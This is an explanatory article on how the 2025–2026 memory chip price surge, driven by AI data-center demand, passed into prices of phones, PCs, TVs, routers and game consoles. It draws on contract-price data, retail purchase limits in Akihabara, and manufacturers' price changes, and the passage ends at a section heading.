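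Price rises for other parts can matter just as much to the buyer. Display panels make up 40–50 percent of a TV's manufacturing cost, according to TrendForce, and their prices also rose in January 2026. A 10 percent rise in panel prices would add 4 to 5 percent to the TV's manufacturing cost, about as much as the rise in memory prices would add, based on TrendForce's January figures.

HP has since decided to stop updating its figure for memory costs, according to *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). From 2027, outsiders will have to estimate those costs from HP's profit margins.

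### From parts cost to retail price

A maker whose parts cost has risen can absorb the increase, add the same number of dollars to the price, or raise the price by the same percentage as the cost. Suppose the PC with $300 of parts sold for $480 before tax. The remaining $180 paid for assembly, transport, the retailer and everyone's profit. Here is what happens when the parts cost goes up to $425:

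| Seller's choice | New price | Price rise | Left after parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the increase | $480 | 0% | $55 |
| Add the same dollars | $605 | 26% | $180 |
| Keep the same percentage margin | $680 | 42% | $255 |

Economists use "pass-through" for the share of a cost increase that reaches the buyer. Here it is zero if the seller absorbs the whole increase, 100 percent if the seller adds the same dollar amount to the price, and 160 percent if the seller keeps the same percentage margin. A seller who absorbs the increase has $55 left to cover what $180 used to cover, and would probably lose money on each PC. A seller who keeps the same percentage margin earns more dollars per PC than before the shortage, if customers still buy.

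Evidence from simpler products favors the middle row. Sangani (2023), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, studied gasoline and several foods, where the amount of raw material in each unit is easy to measure. When the commodity cost rose by a dollar per unit, the retail price eventually rose by about a dollar. If sellers had kept a fixed percentage margin, they would have earned more on each unit as costs rose, but Sangani found no sign of higher operating profits. The comparison with electronics is imperfect because a PC maker, unlike a gas station, can respond to higher costs by putting less of the material in each unit.

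HP appears to have raised its PC prices by roughly as many dollars as its costs rose. In the August–October quarter, its PC division's revenue rose 14 percent from a year earlier while it shipped 29 percent fewer PCs, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026), so revenue per PC rose by about 60 percent. The division's operating margin fell to 3.0 percent from 5.8 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026), but it would have fallen to about 3.6 percent even if HP had earned the same dollars per PC as a year earlier. By this measure, HP absorbed only a little of the increase. The calculation is crude, since the division also sells accessories and services, and businesses were buying more premium PCs.

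Makers can also change the product. In a report that BNN Bloomberg (2026) quoted in June, the bank Morgan Stanley listed redesign alongside absorbing costs, passing them on and losing customers. HP tries cheaper designs and different components before it raises prices, according to Ehsan, and a $699 OmniBook 5 laptop was the first result. Shoppers may then pay the usual price for a PC with less memory.

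### Why cheap devices rise most

A device needs much of its memory to run its software, however cheap the device is. A small TV has to run the same streaming apps as a large one, so memory makes up a larger share of its cost, and a rise in memory prices increases that cost by a larger percentage. If the memory in each TV costs $10 more and the makers raise their prices by exactly $10, a $150 TV goes up by almost 7 percent and a $600 TV by less than 2 percent.

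The same pattern appears in supermarkets. In *Cheapflation Cycles* (2026), Sangani found that when costs go up, the prices of different varieties of a product tend to rise by similar amounts of money, so the cheapest rise most in percentage terms. Figures in NBER's summary of that paper, *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026), imply that when the price of coffee beans rises 10 percent, prices rise by almost 6 percent for the cheapest fifth of coffee products and by less than 2 percent for the most expensive fifth. Sangani also reports evidence of the pattern outside food. Poorer households bear more of the increase because they buy more of the cheap varieties.

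Phones fit this pattern less neatly, because expensive phones contain much more memory than cheap ones. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) estimated in March that the parts cost of a phone with a wholesale price below $200 would rise by 25 percent in the first quarter, with memory reaching 43 percent of the total. Applied in reverse, the formulas imply that memory started at about 29 percent of the parts cost and became 1.9 times as expensive. That increase is at the upper end of what Counterpoint's price data allow, since they show rises of more than 50 percent for DRAM and more than 90 percent for flash.

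Counterpoint expected memory to rise from 25 percent of a mid-range phone's parts cost in the first quarter to 36 percent in the second. For that to happen, memory would have to cost about 70 percent more, which would raise the total parts cost by 17 percent. The increase in memory prices broadly agrees with TrendForce's separate forecast, reported by EMSNow, of second-quarter rises of 58–63 percent for conventional DRAM and 70–75 percent for flash.

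Counterpoint then expected retail prices to rise by around $30 for cheap phones and by $150 to $200 for some flagships. The flagship in its example has 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of flash, compared with 6 and 128 in the cheap phone, and also needs a more expensive processor. A $30 rise is more than 15 percent of a wholesale price below $200, but a rise of $150 to $200 is 15 to 20 percent of the price of a $1,000 phone. On these forecasts, parts costs rise by a larger percentage for cheap phones than for flagships, but retail prices may not.

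Makers of cheap phones and TVs, however, have less profit to absorb a rise in memory prices, and some stop making the product instead. TrendForce expected shipments of 32-inch TVs to fall by 9.1 percent in 2026 as brands moved to larger sets. If a brand drops its cheapest TV, shoppers who would have bought it have to pay more for another, even though no model has gone up in price.

### Why small brands pay more

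The formulas use one memory price, but companies pay different ones. According to IDC, Apple and Samsung can secure memory 12 to 24 months in advance because they have cash and long-term supply agreements. HP had agreements covering its memory needs for all of fiscal 2026, and had halved the time it took to approve parts from new suppliers. Counterpoint said router makers with no secured supply and little bargaining power were the worst affected.

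A company can easily pass on a cost only if its competitors face the same one. Suppose a large router maker pays four times the old price for memory and a small one pays eight times. If memory was originally 3 percent of the parts cost, the large maker's parts costs rise by 9 percent and the small maker's by 21 percent. If the large maker raises its price just enough to cover its own increase, the small one has to absorb the rest of its increase or lose customers. For this reason, IDC expected the largest PC makers to take market share from local brands and small assemblers.

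### Old stock and fixed prices

Higher memory prices take months to reach shops. A maker first uses up the chips it already has, then builds and ships devices with the more expensive ones, while retailers sell their older stock. Asus had about four months of memory in November 2025. If its PCs take another two months to get from the factory to a buyer, the first ones with more expensive memory would reach shoppers about six months after the price rise. Makers with smaller stocks had less time before they needed to use the more expensive chips.

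TV brands brought orders forward and built up stock as prices rose in early 2026, according to TrendForce. This helped push first-quarter shipments up 3.3 percent to 47.12 million sets despite weak demand. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organization, told shoppers that most products then in stores dated from before the shortage and that new 2026 models were arriving with large price increases.

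Contracts can also cause delays, depending on whether they fix the price or only the supply. HP's agreements guaranteed it a supply of memory, but it negotiated prices on a rolling basis. Its memory costs in the quarter to January were roughly what it had planned for, and then prices for the next quarter about doubled. HP could charge its customers new prices immediately in some channels, but needed a few months in others, partly because of existing contracts.

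Some sellers raise prices before their own costs rise. *Delayed Inflation in Supply Chains* (2024), an economics paper, finds that in theory companies that look ahead will raise prices before a supplier's increase reaches them, while shortsighted ones wait. A retailer may charge more for PCs already in its warehouse because it knows that replacements will cost more. Consumer NZ warned shoppers to watch for this.

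Buyers will also have to wait for device prices to fall after memory becomes cheaper. Mike Howard, an analyst at TechInsights, expected lower component prices to take at least a year to reach consumers, according to Egypt Independent. The price of memory sold on its own changes much faster because nobody has to build it into a device first. By late January 2026, the price of a 64-gigabyte Crucial DDR5 kit on Amazon had risen from $145 to $790 in six months, according to the price tracker CamelCamelCamel.

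## Memory prices and purchase limits in Japanese shops

In autumn 2025, memory prices rose much faster for shoppers in Tokyo's Akihabara district than for companies like HP. These shoppers buy memory modules, small circuit boards that hold several chips, to build or upgrade a PC. Anyone could check the shop prices in Akihabara in late 2025, and research firms collect the contract prices that chipmakers agree with phone and PC makers. Both are easier to observe than what the maker of a particular device paid for memory, which analysts have to guess when they estimate the cost of its parts.

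### Contract prices from late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, rose 45–50 percent. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026), published on January 5, forecast another rise of 55–60 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Less than a month later, the firm raised its forecast to 90–95 percent in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). Prices actually rose 93–98 percent, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published in June.

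A PC maker that paid $100 for a batch of memory at the end of 2025 would have budgeted $155 to $160 for the same batch in the first quarter, based on the January forecast. The batch would actually have cost $193 to $198. Contract prices almost tripled over the two quarters.

In January, TrendForce knew supply was tight, but it expected notebook makers to ship fewer machines and put less memory in some of them. By February it was clear that PC makers had shipped more than expected at the end of 2025 and had run short of memory. Even the biggest brands, which had supply agreements, were using up their stocks. The February forecast was also easier to get right because a third of the quarter had already passed.

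TrendForce revised its flash forecast similarly. In January it forecast that contract prices would rise 33–38 percent overall, and at least 40 percent for PC SSDs. In February it raised the overall figure to 55–60 percent.

Increases in contract prices reach buyers at different times. In the last quarter of 2025, contract prices for all DRAM, including HBM, rose 50–55 percent, according to TrendForce. But the industry's revenue rose only 29 percent, even though the three big makers shipped about as many bits as in the previous quarter. Samsung's average selling price rose about 40 percent and Micron's only 17 percent, because Micron had negotiated its prices earlier than its Korean rivals. The gap closed in the next quarter, when revenue rose 81 percent, in line with TrendForce's forecast of an 80–85 percent increase in overall DRAM contract prices.

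Phone makers also negotiated on different timetables. American brands had begun settling most of their first-quarter contracts late in 2025. Chinese brands still had to finish their contracts for the previous quarter. TrendForce did not expect them to make much progress on first-quarter contracts until the end of February, after the Lunar New Year, so they could be two months into the quarter before they knew what their memory would cost.

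Prices kept rising through 2026, but more slowly after the spring.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Rise in DRAM price from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | About $155 billion | 58–63% (forecast) |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | About 20% (average per bit, including HBM) |
| Q4 2026 | | 10–15% (forecast) |

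The revenue figures come from TrendForce, starting with *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). The latest ones appear in a Korean news report, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), which gives growth of 24.5 percent for the third quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figure is calculated from that growth rate. According to the same report, TrendForce expected a smaller rise at the end of the year because long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of the DRAM customers buy, and PC and phone makers were struggling to pay more.

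The contract price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip also rose, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Fortune figures cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. A 16-gigabyte module uses eight of these chips, so the chips for one module cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026.

The older DDR4 chip that analysts use as a benchmark holds half as much. Its price rose from $26 in September 2026 to $27.50 in October, the nineteenth monthly rise in a row, according to figures from the price tracker DRAMeXchange reported in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). Rojas describes these as nineteen monthly records, but the early rises may not have passed the previous peak. The run therefore began in April 2025, before the cloud companies started stocking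 up on server memory, so the early rises probably had more to do with chipmakers' plans to stop making DDR4 than with AI.

Flash memory prices may have been closer to their peak. TechRadar reports that the price of a benchmark flash chip stayed at $30.61 in October 2026, after rising for 21 months in a row.

### Why revenue grew so much faster than shipments

According to Counterpoint Research, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4 percent from the previous quarter. News reports often put the two figures side by side to show that chipmakers were earning more by charging more. That conclusion is right, but the figures cover different periods, as the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 made clear in *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026).

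In the third quarter, revenue rose 24.5 percent by TrendForce's count and shipments rose 4 percent by Counterpoint's. Since revenue is the number of bits sold multiplied by the average price per bit, the average price rose about 20 percent from the previous quarter (1.245 / 1.04 ≈ 1.20).

Over the full year, revenue grew to almost 4.7 times its earlier level. If prices had stayed the same, chipmakers would have had to ship 4.7 times as many bits, far more than their factories could make. Micron had expected industry DRAM shipments to grow about 20 percent in 2026. If they did, the average price per bit must have risen to about 3.9 times its earlier level.

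Counterpoint has published flash figures for the same period. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue rose about 400 percent in a year and shipments rose 14 percent. The average price of a bit of flash therefore rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level.

An average price can also go up because chipmakers sell more of their expensive products, even if PC and phone makers pay the same as before. This happened to some extent in flash. SK Hynix shipped about as much flash in the third quarter as in the second, but its average price rose by more than 20 percent as it sold more data-center SSDs. In DRAM, the expensive product is HBM, and its share of revenue fell, so a shift toward HBM doesn't explain the higher average. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while revenue rose 500 percent for standard DDR memory and almost 400 percent for the low-power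 memory in phones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Revenue grew fastest for the kinds of memory that household devices use, although servers use them too.

PC makers without long-term deals may have paid much more than the average. Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, while the benchmark chips cost $3.00 per gigabit for DDR5 in September and $3.44 for DDR4 in October. One likely reason for the difference is that AI and cloud companies had price ceilings in their long-term contracts.

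### Purchase limits in Akihabara

Ark, a PC shop in Akihabara, put up a sign limiting customers to a total of eight SSDs, memory modules and hard disks from November 1, 2025. These products were scarce for different reasons. Clerks at five shops in the district told Reuters that shortages had pushed prices up sharply in recent weeks. At some stores, a third of products had sold out.

Other shops set tighter limits. One allowed each customer two drives or laptop memory modules and up to four pieces of memory, according to a survey by the Japanese site Akiba PC Hotline, reported by Tom's Hardware. Customers buying a whole new PC could negotiate for more. On November 8, the retailer PC Ones announced on X that it was limiting purchases of some memory products and asking customers not to buy certain others separately. Most of its desktop memory was on back order, and customers could buy only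 one of each product still in stock, according to PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is now restricting PC memory purchases*.

Prices in Akihabara rose faster than contract prices. In mid-October, 32 gigabytes of DDR5, a popular amount for a gaming PC, cost around 17,000 yen, or roughly $110. When Reuters published its report on December 3, it cost over 47,000 yen, or roughly $300, about 2.8 times as much. The price of 128-gigabyte kits had more than doubled to around 180,000 yen.

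These prices cover only two products in one part of Tokyo, and Reuters did not publish a full price history. But American prices also rose steeply, including for the Crucial memory kit on Amazon. Shops everywhere depend on module makers, companies that buy chips and mount them on circuit boards. By January, according to TrendForce, chipmakers were supplying less to both module makers and PC makers. Some large PC makers then bought from module makers at higher prices, competing directly with the shops.

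### What the limits meant

Shops set these limits because they were running low and did not know when they could restock. Deliveries had fallen short of what they expected, and distributors had suspended shipments of some products without saying when they would resume. Without limits, one customer could have bought all of a shop's remaining stock.

The shops were also worried about hoarding. Ark's limit would have stopped someone from buying twenty packs of memory to resell, but it would hardly have affected someone building a single PC, who usually needs one or two packs and one or two drives. With prices rising by 15 percent a week, a reseller could make money just by holding the memory for two weeks.

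The exception for people buying a whole PC suggests that another motive for the limits was profit, because a shop with only a few memory modules left earns more by selling them with a processor, a case and a screen. The shop also needs some memory for the PCs it builds itself. By December, some Japanese shops had stopped taking orders for desktop PCs until the new year, and the American laptop maker Framework had stopped selling memory on its own.

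Conditions at a handful of specialist shops do not prove that all of Japan was short of memory, because these shops serve people who build PCs and carry far less stock than a national chain or a large online store. The week PC Ones announced its limits, Amazon and Newegg in the United States still had plenty of DDR5. PC Gamer suggested that changes in chip production might affect Japanese shops sooner than American ones, which have to wait for goods to cross the ocean.

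Supply in America could have been short even though shelves were full. A shop can make its stock last by raising the price until fewer people want to buy, and American prices were already rising fast. The shops in Akihabara used both higher prices and purchase limits to make their stock last.

The purchase limits are also weak evidence of how much a finished laptop or phone costs. A memory module consists almost entirely of memory chips, so its price follows chip prices far more closely than a laptop's does.

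### Graphics cards and used PCs

Graphics cards, which produce the picture on a gaming PC and carry their own DRAM, became scarce next. In December 2025, Tsukumo eX., one of Akihabara's best-known PC shops, began limiting customers to one card per purchase for Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5060 Ti with 16 gigabytes of memory and higher models, and for AMD's Radeon RX 9000 series. The shop said it still had stock but did not know when the next shipment would arrive, "or if it will arrive at all", according to Tom's Hardware's *Some Japanese shops start rationing GPUs*. Other shops were having trouble restocking cards with as little as 8 gigabytes.

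The limits applied to the graphics cards with the most memory, which suggests that memory was the cause. ITmedia, the Japanese outlet that first reported the story, had heard that Nvidia was no longer supplying memory to the companies that build its cards, so they would have to find their own. But ITmedia had not yet seen card prices rise as memory module prices had. Tsukumo eX. was limiting sales because it expected to run out, and the higher cost of memory had not yet raised its card prices.

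In early January, TrendForce reported that demand for graphics memory had softened because Nvidia had lowered its sales targets for new cards and some PC makers had cut shipments. Prices kept rising because chipmakers produce graphics memory with much the same process as DDR5 and had little spare capacity for it.

High prices also sent shoppers to the second-hand market. Roman Yamashita, who owns the used-parts shop iCON in Akihabara, told Reuters that business was booming. Sofmap, a retailer that also buys and sells used computers, appealed to the public for used PCs on January 7, 2026.

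Second-hand shops rely on people replacing their old computers, and people are less likely to do that when new ones are expensive. High prices also lead more shoppers to want a used PC. Sofmap's appeal fits this pattern and suggests that the shortage had begun to affect whole computers as well as parts. The evidence is weak, however, because dealers in used goods regularly advertise for stock, and neither Sofmap's appeal nor Yamashita's remark gives a figure for how much used prices had risen.

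### How quickly each price moved

The same shortage reached different buyers months apart.

| What the buyer pays for | How soon the price changes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from traders in Shenzhen | Within a day, sometimes an hour | Quotes used to last a month |
| Memory modules in shops | Within days | 32 GB of DDR5 in Akihabara rose to 2.8 times its price in at most seven weeks |
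| Chips under contract | By month or quarter | Conventional DRAM rose to 2.9 times its price in two quarters |
| Graphics cards | After memory modules | Shops set limits in December 2025, before any large price rise |
| Finished PCs, phones and TVs | Often after several months | Makers and shops first sold what they had in stock |

Shops can change their prices at any time, and they set them by what the next delivery is likely to cost. A shop that sells its last memory module for 17,000 yen cannot replace it with that money if the distributor now charges 30,000 yen. A phone maker with a contract, by contrast, pays the agreed price until the next negotiation.

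Shop prices gave an early sign of where contract prices were heading. By early December, the price of the DDR5 in Akihabara had risen about as much as contract prices would by the end of March. The Crucial kit on Amazon had reached about 5.4 times its summer price by late January, while the contract price of a DDR5 chip took until September to rise 5.5-fold. The starting dates differ and these are only two products, so the close match may be partly luck. Shop prices can also overshoot when buyers panic, but in this case the contract prices that device makers pay later rose by a similar amount.

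Prices of finished devices rose later, as makers and retailers used up their old stock. By August 2026, laptops and smartphones had become more expensive, and a computer shop in Hong Kong had pinned articles about the shortage beside its price list for confused customers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

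## What manufacturers announced and what they charged

Device makers began warning of higher prices in November 2025, and many of the largest increases on finished devices came between April and December 2026. Price lists let readers compare a company's warning with what it later charged for the same model. They are better evidence than estimates of parts costs because shoppers could have paid the listed price. Companies usually give a reason when they announce a price, but outsiders can check only the price.

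### Phones

Realme, a Chinese brand that sells many cheap phones in India, gave one of the few warnings specific enough to test. Francis Wong, chief marketing officer of its Indian business, told Reuters in late 2025 that memory costs could force the company to raise phone prices by 20 to 30 percent by June 2026.

The first increases came in February. The price of the Realme 15 rose 12 percent, from Rs 25,999 to Rs 28,999, and that of the 16 Pro+ rose 10 percent, from Rs 39,999 to Rs 43,999 (Gupta, 2026, *Realme increases prices of smartphones by up to Rs 4,000*). On May 1, Realme added another Rs 1,000 to every version of six phones. 91mobiles' *Realme hikes prices for six phones in India* compared the new starting prices with the launch prices.

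| Realme phone, India | Launch price | Price from May 1, 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C71 4G | Rs 7,699 | Rs 11,999 | 56% |
| 15x | Rs 16,999 | Rs 23,999 | 41% |
| 15T | Rs 20,999 | Rs 27,999 | 33% |
| C85 | Rs 16,499 | Rs 20,999 | 27% |
| 16 Pro | Rs 31,999 | Rs 36,999 | 16% |
| 16 Pro+ | Rs 39,999 | Rs 44,999 | 13% |

The average rise is 31 percent, so Wong's warning was only slightly low, and Realme reached that level a month early. The average is rough because it covers phones whose prices Realme had just raised, and because the C71 went on sale in July 2025, months before Wong spoke. The warning was far too low for the cheapest phone, the C71, whose price rose by Rs 4,300. The 16 Pro+ rose by Rs 5,000, although it had cost five times as much.

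The average selling price across all brands in India rose less. It increased 10.4 percent from a year earlier in the first quarter, according to IDC (2026), and 14.4 percent to a record $315 in the second, according to IDC (2026) in August. These averages also depend on which phones people buy. In the first quarter, shipments of phones priced between $400 and $800 grew by about 30 percent while the market shrank, which would have raised the average even if no phone had changed price. But IDC measures prices in dollars, so a falling rupee hides part of the increase that Indian buyers paid.

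Xiaomi, a larger Chinese brand, told Reuters in late 2025 that it would raise prices and sell more premium phones, and that its other businesses would reduce the impact. On December 1, 2026, it raised prices in China for at least the fourth time that year, according to *샤오미 인상 배경은 메모리값 4배 가까이…512GB 폰 부품 원가 1,500위안 늘었다* (송, 2026). The increases ranged from 100 to 1,000 yuan (about $15 to $150) across 14 phones and tablets.

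The Redmi Turbo 5, a mid-range Xiaomi phone, went up in price several times in its first year. These are its prices in China with 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash:

| Date in 2026 | Price | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,999 yuan | Launch, at a promotional price |
| April | 2,299 yuan | Xiaomi ended the promotion |
| August 2 | 2,599 yuan | Increase of 300 yuan |
| By the end of November | 2,799 yuan | Further increase of 200 yuan |
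| December 1 | 3,299 yuan | Increase of 500 yuan |

The launch price comes from My Mobile India's *Redmi Turbo 5 Launched With 6.59-inch 1.5K 120Hz AMOLED Display*, the April price from Gizmochina (2026), and the December price from Вильтовский's *Xiaomi подняла цены на 14 смартфонов и планшетов*. The two prices in between are calculated from the reported increases. Вильтовский gives the total rise as 65 percent, which is the increase an early buyer avoided, but it includes the end of a discount that Xiaomi would have ended at some point anyway. The phone's price rose 43 percent from the standard 2,299 yuan.

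Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, said in April that memory of the same specification had become almost four times as expensive in a year. He said this added about 1,500 yuan to the parts cost of a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of flash. The Turbo 5 in the table has half as much flash, so its parts cost had probably risen by less than 1,500 yuan by then, though memory prices kept climbing afterward. Its total price increase of 1,300 yuan is therefore roughly what Xiaomi would have added if it had passed on only the extra cost.

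The prices of expensive phones rose by a smaller percentage. In December, Xiaomi raised the price of the 18 Fold, a folding phone that had been on sale for three months, by 1,000 yuan to 11,999 yuan, an increase of only 9 percent. The Redmi Note 17 and Note 17 Pro each went up by 300 yuan. Черников also found in *Xiaomi подняла цены на 14 смартфонов и планшетов в Китае* that mid-range phones were affected most.

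Xiaomi also raised prices in Japan, after announcing in August that it could no longer absorb the higher costs. On September 1, the Xiaomi 17T Pro with 256 gigabytes of storage rose 17 percent, from 119,800 to 139,800 yen. Three days later, the cheaper POCO X8 Pro Max rose 25 percent, from 79,980 to 99,980 yen, according to Sharma (2026), in *Another major Android phone maker caves to soaring RAM costs*.

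Xiaomi earned more from each phone, as it had planned, but sold far fewer. Sharma cites Reuters figures showing that in the second quarter of 2026, Xiaomi's phone revenue fell 7.5 percent from a year earlier and its shipments fell 26 percent. Revenue per phone therefore rose 25 percent, through some mix of higher prices and more expensive models. In the third quarter, shipments were down 29 percent (Moon, 2026, *Xiaomi shipments plunge 29% as Samsung holds lead amid memory crunch*). Xiaomi had won many of its customers with low prices, and memory costs were eroding that advantage.

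Its Chinese competitors also raised prices. On September 1, Huawei added 800 yuan to every version of the Mate 80, an increase of 11 to 17 percent, and Honor raised its two Power 2 phones by 19 and 20 percent, to 3,199 and 3,599 yuan. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Honor, Other Chinese Smartphone Makers Hike Prices by Up to 20%* quotes a distribution manager as saying that the new prices applied online first and would reach physical shops gradually.

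New models also started at higher prices than the ones they replaced. The standard versions of four flagship phones launched in September by Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and Honor cost 500 to 1,100 yuan more than their predecessors, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese phone makers raise prices as memory costs bite* (2026). Versions with more storage cost up to 3,000 yuan more.

Apple raised the prices of its computers and tablets in June 2026, but not the iPhone's. This was weak evidence that Apple would absorb the higher cost of memory permanently, because it usually keeps US iPhone prices steady between its September launches. Reuters' *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers* had pointed out this practice in January. By late August, Bloomberg expected the next models to cost more.

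### Computers

PC makers' warnings are harder to check against actual laptop prices, because companies such as Dell and Lenovo sell each laptop in many versions and change prices often. HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, said in November 2025 that the company would raise PC prices because of memory. TrendForce reported that Dell and Lenovo planned to raise prices by up to 20 percent early in 2026. BGR's *8 Gadgets That Could Jump In Price Due To The RAM Shortage* reported that by March, Dell was talking about increases of 15 to 20 percent and Lenovo had announced new pricing for the year.

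HP's accounts are the best indirect evidence of what it charged. Its revenue per PC rose 60 percent. Even if half of that rise came from customers choosing more premium machines, HP raised prices by more than the 20 percent that TrendForce had reported for its two main rivals. Asus had said only that it would adjust prices as needed, which is too vague to check against its later prices.

Price changes are easier to track at smaller companies with only a few products. BGR lists old and new prices for three small computers as of March 2026.

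| Computer | Price at launch | Price by March 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, 16 GB | $120 | $205 | 71% |
| Orange Pi 5B, 16 GB | $149 | $311.99 | 109% |
| Framework Desktop, 128 GB | $1,999 | $2,459 | 23% |

Raspberry Pi sells its computer as a bare circuit board without a screen, battery or case, so memory accounts for much of what the buyer pays for. Its chief executive called the rise in memory costs "painful" when announcing price increases in December 2025. The Raspberry Pi's price rose by about $5.30 per gigabyte of memory, and the Framework's by $3.60. Those amounts are close enough, for two such different machines, to suggest the same cause. The Orange Pi's price rose by about $10 per gigabyte, perhaps because its maker had less bargaining power.

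Apple waited longer than the other big computer makers to raise prices, then raised them all at once. The price of a MacBook Pro rose from $1,699 on Monday, June 22, 2026, to $1,999 that Thursday, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*. Fortune (2026) reported that the MacBook Neo, Apple's cheapest laptop, rose from $599 to $699, that Mac prices rose 15 to 20 percent and iPad prices 15 to 25 percent, and that other retailers were slower to change their prices.

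Apple said that it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly". According to Nellis and Soni, in *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*, the company said it could no longer shield customers from the cost of memory and storage. In January, analysts had expected Apple to cope better than its rivals because it buys memory under contract and in huge quantities. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, had also warned that Apple "isn't immune". The contracts delayed its price increases by only a few months.

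### Televisions

Samsung, the largest TV maker, gave a vague warning at CES in January. Its co-chief executive, TM Roh, said some effect on prices was "inevitable", according to TechRadar's *Samsung warns of TV price hikes as AI eats all the chips*. The article predicted that prices of cheap sets would rise first, because their makers earn the least on each one. TrendForce also called higher TV prices "unavoidable" that month, according to Axios' *The AI boom could make TVs more expensive*.

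BGR reported in March that most smart TV prices were not yet rising. That is consistent with the large stocks of sets that brands had built up, and with the timetable that Marco Mezger, an executive at the memory company Neumonda, gave Axios in February. He thought shoppers could feel a broader effect within six to 12 months, but did not expect empty shelves "tomorrow".

There is less evidence of TV prices later in 2026 than of phone or console prices. Consumer NZ told shoppers that new models were arriving with large price increases. In the summer, Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* included TVs among the products that memory had made more expensive, but did not give old and new prices for any set. TV prices are also hard to compare from year to year. Brands replace their models every spring and shops then discount the old ones, so a new set can look expensive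 beside last year's even in a normal year. Samsung was probably right that prices would rise, but its warning was too vague about the amount to check.

A TV contains 1 to 8 gigabytes of DRAM, according to Axios, compared with about 16 in an ordinary computer. The extra memory cost alone would add only a few percent to the price of a large TV, which a shopper could easily miss among the usual sales.

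### Routers, streaming devices and tablets

Amazon sells many of the cheap connected devices that suppliers had expected to be affected most. In the summer of 2026, it raised the prices of its Fire TV devices, Kindle e-readers, Eero routers and basic smart speaker, the Echo Dot, which went from $50 to $80, according to Consumer Reports.

Whether memory alone could explain a 60 percent increase on a small speaker depends on which memory the speaker uses. If Amazon passed on its extra cost dollar for dollar and the price of its memory had quadrupled, the memory would originally have cost $10, a fifth of the speaker's old price. If the price of memory had risen sevenfold, as Counterpoint reported for the older chips in broadband equipment, the original cost would have been $5. The second figure is more believable, though Amazon may also have decided to earn more on a speaker that it used to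 sell very cheaply.

Broadband providers faced the same increase on the routers and set-top boxes that they give or rent to customers. Counterpoint warned in February that providers could struggle to get enough routers. In March, BGR predicted that free routers with new internet connections would soon disappear, but it named no provider that had stopped offering them. Households that rent a router don't see its price, so they would notice the effects later, as a higher monthly fee, an older router or a longer wait for a replacement.

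Tablet price increases varied widely. iPad prices rose by as much as a quarter in June. Xiaomi raised its tablet prices by only 2,000 to 10,000 yen in Japan in September and by 100 to 300 yuan in China in December, much smaller increases than for many of its phones.

### Game consoles

Microsoft and Sony publish one price for each console in each country, so the increases are easy to measure. Sony's new prices took effect on April 2, 2026, according to PlayStation, and Microsoft's on August 1. The US prices below are based on the companies' announcements, a list in Gematsu's *Xbox Series global price increase announced* (2026), and the increases reported in PC Gamer's *Sony hikes the PS5 price by $100, PS5 Pro by $150*.

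| Console, United States | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | $549.99 | $649.99 | 18% |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | $749.99 | $899.99 | 20% |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $399.99 | $499.99 | 25% |
| Xbox Series S, 1 TB | $449.99 | $599.99 | 33% |
| Xbox Series X Digital | $599.99 | $749.99 | 25% |
| Xbox Series X | $649.99 | $799.99 | 23% |

Nintendo raised the price of its Switch 2 as well, by $50 in the United States.

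In a statement on June 25, Microsoft said that memory and storage for its Xbox consoles had become more than 2.5 times as expensive, and that it expected the price to double again by the fall of 2027 (Xbox, 2026). It added that companies typically sell consoles for less than they cost to make. A company that does this has no profit on the hardware to absorb higher costs.

The numbers in that explanation are plausible. Memory used to make up about 15 percent of a console's parts cost, according to TrendForce figures in TechRadar's *‘Every price rise this generation has been a test'*. If the parts of a Series X cost roughly its old price of $650, which is a guess, memory came to about $98, and memory at 2.5 times the price would add $146. Microsoft raised the console's price by $150, so on this estimate it passed on roughly the increase in its memory costs.

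Sony blamed "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" and did not mention memory. Its earlier reasons were also broad: "high global inflation rates" in 2022 and "a challenging economic environment" in August 2025, according to PC Gamer. After Microsoft's announcement in June, Sony came closer to discussing costs. It did not want to sell hardware "at significant losses", according to *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses"* (Lowry, 2026).

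### Increases that no price tag shows
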